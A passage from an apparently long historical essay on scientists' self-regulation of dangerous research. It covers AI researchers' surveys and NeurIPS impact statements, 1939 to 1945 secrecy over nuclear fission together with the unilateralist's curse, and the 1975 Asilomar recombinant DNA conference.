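Of all respondents, 29% agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about 40% disagreed. Opinion seems to have moved towards caution since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Wanting to slow or stop development is a stronger position than opposing maximum speed, so the change may be larger than the two figures suggest. But different researchers may have answered the two surveys, and people who are worried about AI have more reason to answer one about its dangers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies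 signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development.

The American public holds similar views. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in the wording of the questions may explain much of the range. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten adults also wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. A researcher who thought in 2024 that the public worried too much about AI would now find that many colleagues agree with the public, at least about speed.

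### Review before publication

In the 2019 survey of machine-learning authors, most respondents supported openness about every part of their research, but 59% also supported "pre-publication review" for work with some chance of causing harm. Far fewer of the life scientists surveyed in 2007 wanted rules restricting publication.

AI researchers were not necessarily more cautious than life scientists. Zhang and colleagues asked about a review by machine-learning institutions to assess possible harms, and such a review may still end in full publication. Most people in both fields accepted review by fellow scientists. They disagree about what should happen when a review finds a problem, and their support for review does not settle that question.

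Who does the reviewing also matters. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from zero to three, how far they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations received the highest ratings, both above two. Respondents who did research in the United States gave the US military 0.73, whereas the American public gave it 1.56. A review run by a scientific society would therefore probably meet less resistance than one run by a defence ministry, even if both applied the same tests.

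While 84% of the respondents thought that authors must always give a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought that they must always share the trained model. Most respondents therefore left room for withholding the model, which is often the easiest part to misuse. Someone with the model can simply run it, whereas someone with only a description needs data, computing power and skill to build the system.

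By 2024, however, most of the UCL respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which usually means that anyone may download and modify them. The two results are compatible, since a person can favour open models in general without thinking that every author must release one. The UCL team did not define "open source", and AI researchers disagree about what it means. Still, the second result suggests that many researchers would disapprove of withholding a model unless its developers gave a good reason.

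### What authors wrote when a conference asked

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society, both good and bad. But researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

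In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the impact statements that researchers wrote for their NeurIPS 2020 papers. The researchers wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways of reducing harm. Their statements differed in how specific they were, how certain they sounded, and whether they dealt mainly with benefits or harms. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the papers at the conference. They concluded that researchers needed better incentives and clearer guidance, and that the process needed more transparency and discussion.

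Authors had an incentive to be vague, because describing a serious danger in detail gave reviewers something to object to, and a few bland sentences met the requirement at no risk. The statements are therefore uncertain evidence of what researchers believed. A vague one may come from someone who hadn't thought of any dangers or who preferred not to mention them.

In 2021 NeurIPS stopped requiring the statements and introduced a long checklist, which included a question on whether authors had discussed possible negative effects. The organisers also published ethics guidelines and appointed ethics reviewers, and papers could now be rejected on ethical grounds. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), David Liu and colleagues read 231 impact statements from 2021. They looked at whom authors made responsible for preventing harm, and whether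 authors wrote as if they could do anything about it themselves. Some did and some did not, so the division of moral labour that the UCL team later suspected is disputed among authors.

Interviews help to explain why many authors had so little to say. Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers in various branches of computer science for *"That's important, but..."* (2023). The researchers generally thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, but they rarely did so. They had no established procedure for it, and academia rewarded them for making progress and publishing quickly. Their account closely matches that of the American life scientists surveyed in 2022, though 20 people are too few to represent a profession.

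The interviews also seem to support the public's view of AI scientists on one point. Americans rated them lower for causing unintended consequences, and the computer scientists interviewed admitted that they seldom looked for such consequences in advance.

NeurIPS has since made its checklist compulsory again, and for the 2025 conference the organisers rejected papers submitted without it. Authors had to say whether their paper discussed both positive and negative effects on society, and the organisers told them to consider harm from correct use, wrong results and misuse. Authors also had to say what safeguards they had put in place before releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" to either question, and the organisers would not reject a paper solely for a "no" that came with a reason.

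A checklist like this gives computer scientists some of the procedure they said they lacked, but they usually first see it when they are preparing to submit a paper. By then they have built the system and want to publish. A funder could ask applicants the same questions before the work began, when the plan would be much easier to change.

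## Physicists and nuclear fission, 1939 to 1957

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin found that neutrons can split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process soon known as fission. Each split releases energy. If it also releases enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which could be used in a power station or a bomb. Only a few laboratories could look for those neutrons in early 1939, and a physicist in New York wanted all of them to keep their results secret.

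Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, when nobody knew of an element that could sustain one. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists did not believe his chain reaction would work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time. They also disliked secrecy on principle and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

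### Szilard's appeal and the answer from Paris

In January 1939 Szilard took his worry to Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Fascist Italy and was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. When Szilard asked him to keep fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume one would happen and prepare for it.

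On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team he believed was looking for the same neutrons. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled saying that nobody should publish if the neutrons turned out to exist. By Weart's account, he was more tentative in the letter itself, writing that physicists might need to keep such results out of print but had not decided anything, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris team reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

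The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. After he heard about the Paris paper, he felt there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

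At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep it secret, but he went along with the attempt.

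Joliot-Curie replied in early April that he had studied the question and would publish. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, Smyth attributes his refusal to a letter that some Americans had already sent to the *Physical Review*. The French did think the news was leaking in America, partly because they had misunderstood a press report about a harmless side effect of fission. But Weart found several other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and expected industrial power long before any bomb. If his team lost the race to publish, it might also lose the money to develop nuclear energy. The team also doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, which as far as they knew was proposed by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

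On 22 April *Nature* printed the team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, physicists and chemists wrote to two ministries about uranium, and official research followed.

### Why one optimist is enough

Szilard's plan was vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because it needed every group that had measured the number of neutrons to stay silent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the curse arises even when everyone is careful and well-meaning.

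Suppose five groups have a result that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. Each group then has an 80% chance of holding back, so the chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%, and the chance that at least one publishes is about 67%. With ten groups, it is about 89%. In general, if each of *N* groups has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

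In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each group's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error. The probability *p* therefore depends on how harmful publication is. If publication would be disastrous, hardly any group will misjudge it. The curse is strongest when publication would do only slightly more harm than good, because a small error is enough to make it look worthwhile.

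The calculation changes if the groups' judgements are not independent. If all the groups rely on the same evidence and make the same error, they will be right or wrong together, and the risk stays at 20% however many groups there are. The physicists of 1939 shared the mistaken belief that a bomb would need many tons of natural uranium, because nobody had seriously considered separating out uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that makes a practical weapon possible. Fermi, Bohr and Joliot-Curie therefore all thought a bomb was a distant prospect, and asking one another would only have confirmed this view.

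When groups consult, they can correct errors that they don't share. They can also agree to be bound by a vote, which takes the decision away from the most optimistic group. If the same five groups vote, at least three must be wrong before anyone publishes, which has about a 6% chance. With ten groups, the chance of a majority for publishing is less than 1%. Adding groups therefore makes a binding vote safer, although it increases the danger when each group decides separately. Fermi accepted such a vote at Columbia, and American molecular biologists halted some experiments by consensus before the Asilomar conference of 1975.

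Consultation has its own risks. Szilard, for example, could not ask for silence about fission without explaining why it was dangerous. Groups that cannot safely consult can still protect themselves by publishing only if they think most of the others would agree. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that each group ask what it should believe if it turned out to be the only one in favour of publishing.

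The Paris decision fits the model only in part. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good and disagrees only about what it requires. The French also feared losing credit and funds to a rival. A group in that position may publish a result it considers harmful because it expects someone else to. It might hold back if it believed its rivals' promise to wait, but a better estimate of the danger would not stop it. Weisskopf's plan offered a promise that rivals would wait, but the French did not believe it.

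It is also uncertain whether publication did more harm than good. It stimulated research in Britain as well as Germany, and Germany never came close to a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might not have improved history overall, since many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such successes may be easier to remember than the failures.

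Scientists' restraint is also easy to forget. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed the extra neutrons himself and decided to tell nobody, and others may well have done the same. After war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was the greater danger and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit that disclosure with starting the British bomb project.

### The review committee of 1940

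When the war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the neutral United States kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to act on secrecy, but by April 1940 he had received only an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already begun delaying publication of his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a nuclear reactor could probably be built, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, and Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard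 persuaded him to delay publication as well.

In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process that Turner had described. They had not broken any agreement, because they had not realized that their work had anything to do with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Private appeals could not have prevented the publication, since Szilard could only approach people whose work he had heard of, and authors could only volunteer papers they knew to be sensitive.

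Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council in April 1940. The council set up a committee and put Breit in charge of its work on uranium. He wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones for publication and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

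Breit's plan dealt with two of the objections from Paris. Because it applied to every author, nobody had to trust a rival's promise, and the recorded dates protected claims to priority. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists extra for papers they could not publish, since they had not yet established reputations. The war probably did more than any of this to win people over. Ernest Lawrence, who led the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit as France was falling that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

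The arrangement was voluntary and did not involve the government, yet within weeks it covered all American research on fission. The physicists eventually published their papers. In a letter of March 1946, reproduced in APS News (2024), John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, told the president of the American Physical Society that he was sending a group of the withheld papers for publication. He warned that they might attract criticism because they dealt with matters once regarded as classified.

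### What the silence achieved

The best-known claim that secrecy worked concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was convenient, while the alternative, heavy water, was scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, later asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

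In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured a much higher neutron absorption in graphite than Fermi had. The German project gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart concluded that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the wartime measurements and reached a different view. Physicists express neutron absorption as a cross section, in effect the size of the target a nucleus presents. For carbon, Fermi and Anderson got 3.0 millibarns and Bothe got 7.5. The modern value is about 3.15, so Fermi and Anderson were very close, though probably by luck. Impurities in their graphite should have raised the result, and when the American project repeated the measurement in 1942, it got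 4.9.

Bothe's figure was wrong, but his practical conclusion was sound. Park and colleagues estimate that the best German industrial graphite had two to five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity, chiefly boron, as the American samples. The Germans could have learned from Fermi's figure that the problem was their graphite, not carbon itself. But Werner Heisenberg had already predicted a value of 3.0, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment. A German army review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurities and concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

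The Americans avoided the same problem because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and the government gave them the highest priority for using it. German imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi obtained the figure he withheld. After the war a manager at Siemens claimed that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. That would have met little of the need, since the Americans wanted about 250 tons for their first reactor. Publishing Fermi's figure might still have encouraged the Germans to search harder for pure graphite, but it could hardly have given them the material.

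The Germans also had a more general reason for making little progress. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, the historian Mark Walker concluded that German officials and scientists did not believe anyone could build nuclear weapons in time to use them in the war. Turner's paper on plutonium would probably have told them more than Fermi's figure, but they would have needed a working reactor to act on it.

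American secrecy about nuclear research helped reveal the bomb project to the Soviet Union. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium can undergo fission spontaneously, without being struck by a neutron. Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, a supporter of the Soviet bomb project, as recalling that the lack of any American response to the discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb. Flerov then noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, and drew the same conclusion. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

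American scientists did little to conceal that they were withholding research. During the war, TIME reported that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it was coming out once a month instead of twice.

Flerov's inference may not have mattered much. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British bomb project, reviewed David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995. He wrote that it was unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, because Soviet spies had obtained a secret British report saying that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet project moved slowly until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked and Stalin ordered a crash programme. By then Soviet scientists also had detailed information from a spy at Los Alamos, the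 laboratory that designed the bomb. Keeping results out of journals, as the physicists' committee could do, did not prevent leaks by people inside the project.

### Scientists and the use of the bomb

The physicists had introduced secrecy to keep the bomb from Hitler. Once the US Army took over the project, secrecy also made it hard for them to discuss what their own governments would do with the weapon. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, describes how younger scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory began to debate the future of nuclear energy in 1944, without knowing that their seniors were doing the same. The army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

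Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill that year to consider sharing the technology with all nations, including the Soviet Union, as a basis for international control. Churchill angrily refused. Einstein then suggested that he and Bohr themselves inform leading scientists in the most important countries. This was another chance for unilateral disclosure, but Bohr turned it down because he thought they should obey wartime security rules.

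By the end of 1944, the main reason for building the bomb had disappeared. Rotblat had joined the work at Los Alamos for fear of a German weapon, and he left after learning that the Germans had given theirs up. Byers found that few others there asked whether they should continue. Richard Feynman later said with some regret that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Rotblat's departure did not slow the project or start a debate, in part because he agreed to tell his colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons.

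By 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work, and its scientists had more time to think. In June a committee led by the chemist and physicist James Franck wrote to the Secretary of War, urging the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). The committee members expected other countries to have such weapons within ten years, and believed that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. A surprise attack, they argued, would make the United States hard to trust when it later proposed one. They recommended a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

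When Franck's group finished its report, the government's advisory committee had already decided, ten days earlier on 1 June, that the bomb should be used as soon as possible and without warning (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017). The Secretary of War still asked four scientific advisers for their opinion. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, replied on 16 June that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

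This did not really answer Franck. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, point out that his committee wanted to impress the Allies and make arms control possible, while the advisers considered only whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The advisers had a reasonable case on that narrower question, since an explosion over Tokyo Bay would have left no lasting evidence of its power. Von Hippel and Yoshida also doubt that restraint would have prevented an arms race with Stalin. Franck's report had more influence after the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published it in May 1946, when it became a founding document of nuclear arms control.

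In July Compton had his colleague Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago scientists. About two-thirds of the academic staff whom Daniels approached voted, and Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave these totals:

| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
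| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and not use the bomb in the war | 3 | 2% |

Gizmodo reports that people have read the poll in opposite ways, as showing either that 87% of the voters accepted some military use or that only 15% wanted to use the bomb immediately. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It could have meant bombing an empty forest or a naval base, and an official who wanted to could even have applied the phrase to Hiroshima. The poll does show that most of these scientists wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender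 before full use of the bomb, but it had no visible effect on policy.

Szilard wanted scientists to say so publicly. On 17 July he and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Truman probably never saw it. Szilard did not expect the petition to stop the bombing, but he thought it important that many scientists go on record against it. Officials later drew up lists that classed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with these details, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate against signers.

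### From the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to Pugwash

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, well within the ten years that Franck's committee had predicted. By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing hydrogen bombs, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. That July, Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that Einstein had signed shortly before he died. It warned that a war with such weapons might end the human race, urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. The 11 signatories included Rotblat, Joliot-Curie and Percy Bridgman, who had argued eight years earlier that society should not hold scientists responsible for the uses of their discoveries.

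The meeting took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The twenty-two participants were mostly scientists, among them Szilard and Rotblat, and came from countries including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They discussed fallout from nuclear tests, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibility of scientists. No government gave up any weapons as a result, and both superpowers continued testing.

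Pugwash gave scientists from the two blocs a regular way to talk about weapons in private, which Stalin's purges and wartime secrecy had made almost impossible. Participants helped work out technical ideas for later arms control agreements, including the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The participants' influence is hard to separate from that of the governments, which had their own reasons for wanting a treaty. Rotblat became president of the conferences and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

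Governments had also begun to reopen contacts between scientists before the first Pugwash meeting, notably at an official conference on peaceful nuclear energy in Geneva in 1955. Peierls remembered a young Soviet physicist around that time telling an American how glad he was that "we have been told to be nice and friendly to you."

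## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference, 1973 to 1977

In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists openly published their new methods for combining genes, but asked colleagues around the world to put off some of the experiments. Leo Szilard had taken the opposite approach to fission in 1939, when he wanted physicists to go on studying it but keep the results to themselves.

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different sources that researchers have joined in a test tube. The biochemist Maxine Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, described a typical experiment. Researchers start with a vector, a piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The vector may be a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry). They cut it with an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends, cut the DNA of another organism the same way, and let the pieces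 join. Then they put the joined DNA into a host cell, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the foreign genes as it multiplies.

### How the alarm began

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts these events using archives, interviews and tapes. Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and issued the American rules on recombinant DNA, so he is not a neutral historian.

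In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer reported that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. By one account, he had promised Cohen that he would say nothing about it. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the matter.

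Singer and Söll (1973) wrote to the academy's president that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to recommend "specific actions or guidelines should that seem necessary". The participants had also voted to publish the letter, which appeared in *Science* in September.

The academy asked Berg to lead the committee. He already knew that his restraint had not stopped anyone else. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists requesting plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up two years earlier. Less worried scientists were about to go ahead, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

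Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. In July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it
- joining the DNA of animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

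They feared that *E. coli* might carry such DNA into people and pass it to other bacteria. They also advised caution in putting any animal DNA into bacteria, asked the NIH to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting to be held early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

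Boyer and Cohen were among the 11 signers. Cohen had not been at the April meeting, and according to Fredrickson's sources he worried that a committee of cancer researchers would restrict his field. He threatened to write his own letter, and Berg invited him to sign the committee's. The academy's president insisted that the committee's letter not look like a private one. The appeal therefore came from the technique's inventors and had the backing of an official body, both of which Szilard had lacked when he approached the French physicists.

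### Why the moratorium held

Many scientists protested. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, wished that the Americans had written "less pompously". He was annoyed partly because *Nature* had dropped a word from the letter, which made it seem to ban his long-standing research. Yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". The signers had arranged no inspections, so the phrase can only mean that nobody knows of a breach.

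Starting in 1972, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis shared certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions, but some of them broke it. The 1974 moratorium had several advantages over Lewis's agreement.

Very few people could do the experiments, so it was possible to keep things more or less under control, the virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025). These researchers met at the same conferences and read the same journals. None of them could have claimed credit for a deferred experiment without revealing the breach.

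They also depended on a few public funders. The NIH was a major source of money for American molecular biology and supported some European laboratories. In France, the state research agency reviewed its grants that summer and imposed a moratorium similar to the American one, so the pause was hardly voluntary for French scientists.

Finally, the moratorium was limited. It covered only two kinds of experiment, and everyone knew that a meeting early the next year would consider how to resume them, whereas the 1939 plan for secrecy about fission had no end date. A researcher who waited seven months lost no ground to rivals who were also waiting.

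### The conference

From 24 to 27 February 1975, about 150 scientists chosen by Berg met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the audience that if it could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

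A panel on plasmids proposed detailed restrictions. Anderson asked which of its members had experience handling organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. A panel on animal viruses thought existing precautions for tumour viruses were mostly enough. Lewis, its only dissenter, wanted researchers to wait for safer vectors.

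On the second afternoon, the British biologist Sydney Brenner called for "biological containment" in addition to sealed laboratories. Researchers could work with bacteria and vectors so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. A group of virus specialists worked late and had a design for a safer vector by morning.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what might happen if an experiment hurt someone. One suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, and the next morning an overwhelming majority supported Brenner's proposal to let work proceed with safeguards.

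Just before lunch, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording. The scientists probably agreed less than the vote suggests. Anderson, for one, later said he had voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

### Matching containment to risk

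The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) rests on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg and colleagues admitted that the first estimates would be intuitive, so they recommended starting with strict precautions and changing them as evidence came in. They described four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on leaving. They still asked researchers to defer a few experiments, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous pathogens.

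An NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting. Over the next 16 months the agency held public meetings and debated three drafts, and on 23 June 1976 it issued detailed guidelines. It described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). The guidelines set separate scales for physical and biological containment. The physical scale ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated laboratory. The biological scale, which applied to *E. coli*, had three levels. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, K-12, with suitable vectors. EK2 meant a weakened system that had passed laboratory tests, and EK3 meant one that had also passed tests in animals or people.

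Researchers found the level they needed by looking up where their foreign DNA came from. The table gives examples for "shotgun" experiments, which put a mixture of an organism's DNA fragments into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants that carry no disease and make no toxin | P2 | EK1 |
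| Adult cold-blooded vertebrates that make no toxin | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Adult primates | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because it was the most likely to include a hidden virus that could infect people, or genes that could act in the human body. Fragments with unknown contents were more worrying than a gene whose function was known, so a researcher who purified a harmless piece of bird DNA to 99% could drop one level on either scale. This gave scientists a reason to make their experiments safer, because they could then work in cheaper laboratories.

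The scheme was weak because nobody had good data on the risks. Fredrickson concedes that one Asilomar panel had assigned its levels arbitrarily. The scheme still restricted research. Singer noted that nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, so work with adult primate DNA required a P4 laboratory, and few existed.

The estimates turned out to be too high. Participants at a 1977 conference dismissed the fear that K-12 would become a dangerous gut pathogen, and the NIH relaxed the rules substantially from the end of 1978. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that hundreds of millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. Scientists did not have this evidence in 1974, so their caution was not unreasonable. The episode also shows the value of requiring someone to review such rules.

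The guidelines were not law, but federal agencies could enforce them on the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies that used their own money could ignore them, although the NIH expected most to comply.

### People and subjects left out

The only non-scientists at Asilomar, apart from the press, were four lawyers. One of them recalled in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that their task was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish an accident. Nobody there represented laboratory technicians, neighbours or patients.

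Nine biologists from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter. They did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out copies, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy, thought the organisers could have invited health, environmental and workplace-safety organisations, though he admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the discussion.

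The agenda was also narrow. The historian Charles Weiner, in a passage quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting had dealt with "the means, not the ends" of genetic engineering. The meeting left out the genetic alteration of people and the deliberate abuse of the research. Berg replied that gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, while scientists were already planning the risky experiments, and that three days were barely enough to discuss safety.

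His reply is persuasive about crops and gene therapy, but weaker about weapons. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the organisers left weapons out because people thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely settled the matter. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the biologist and historian Matthew Cobb (2025) reports that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. An open debate would hardly have exposed them, but because the conference considered only accidents, its rules gave little protection against malicious researchers.

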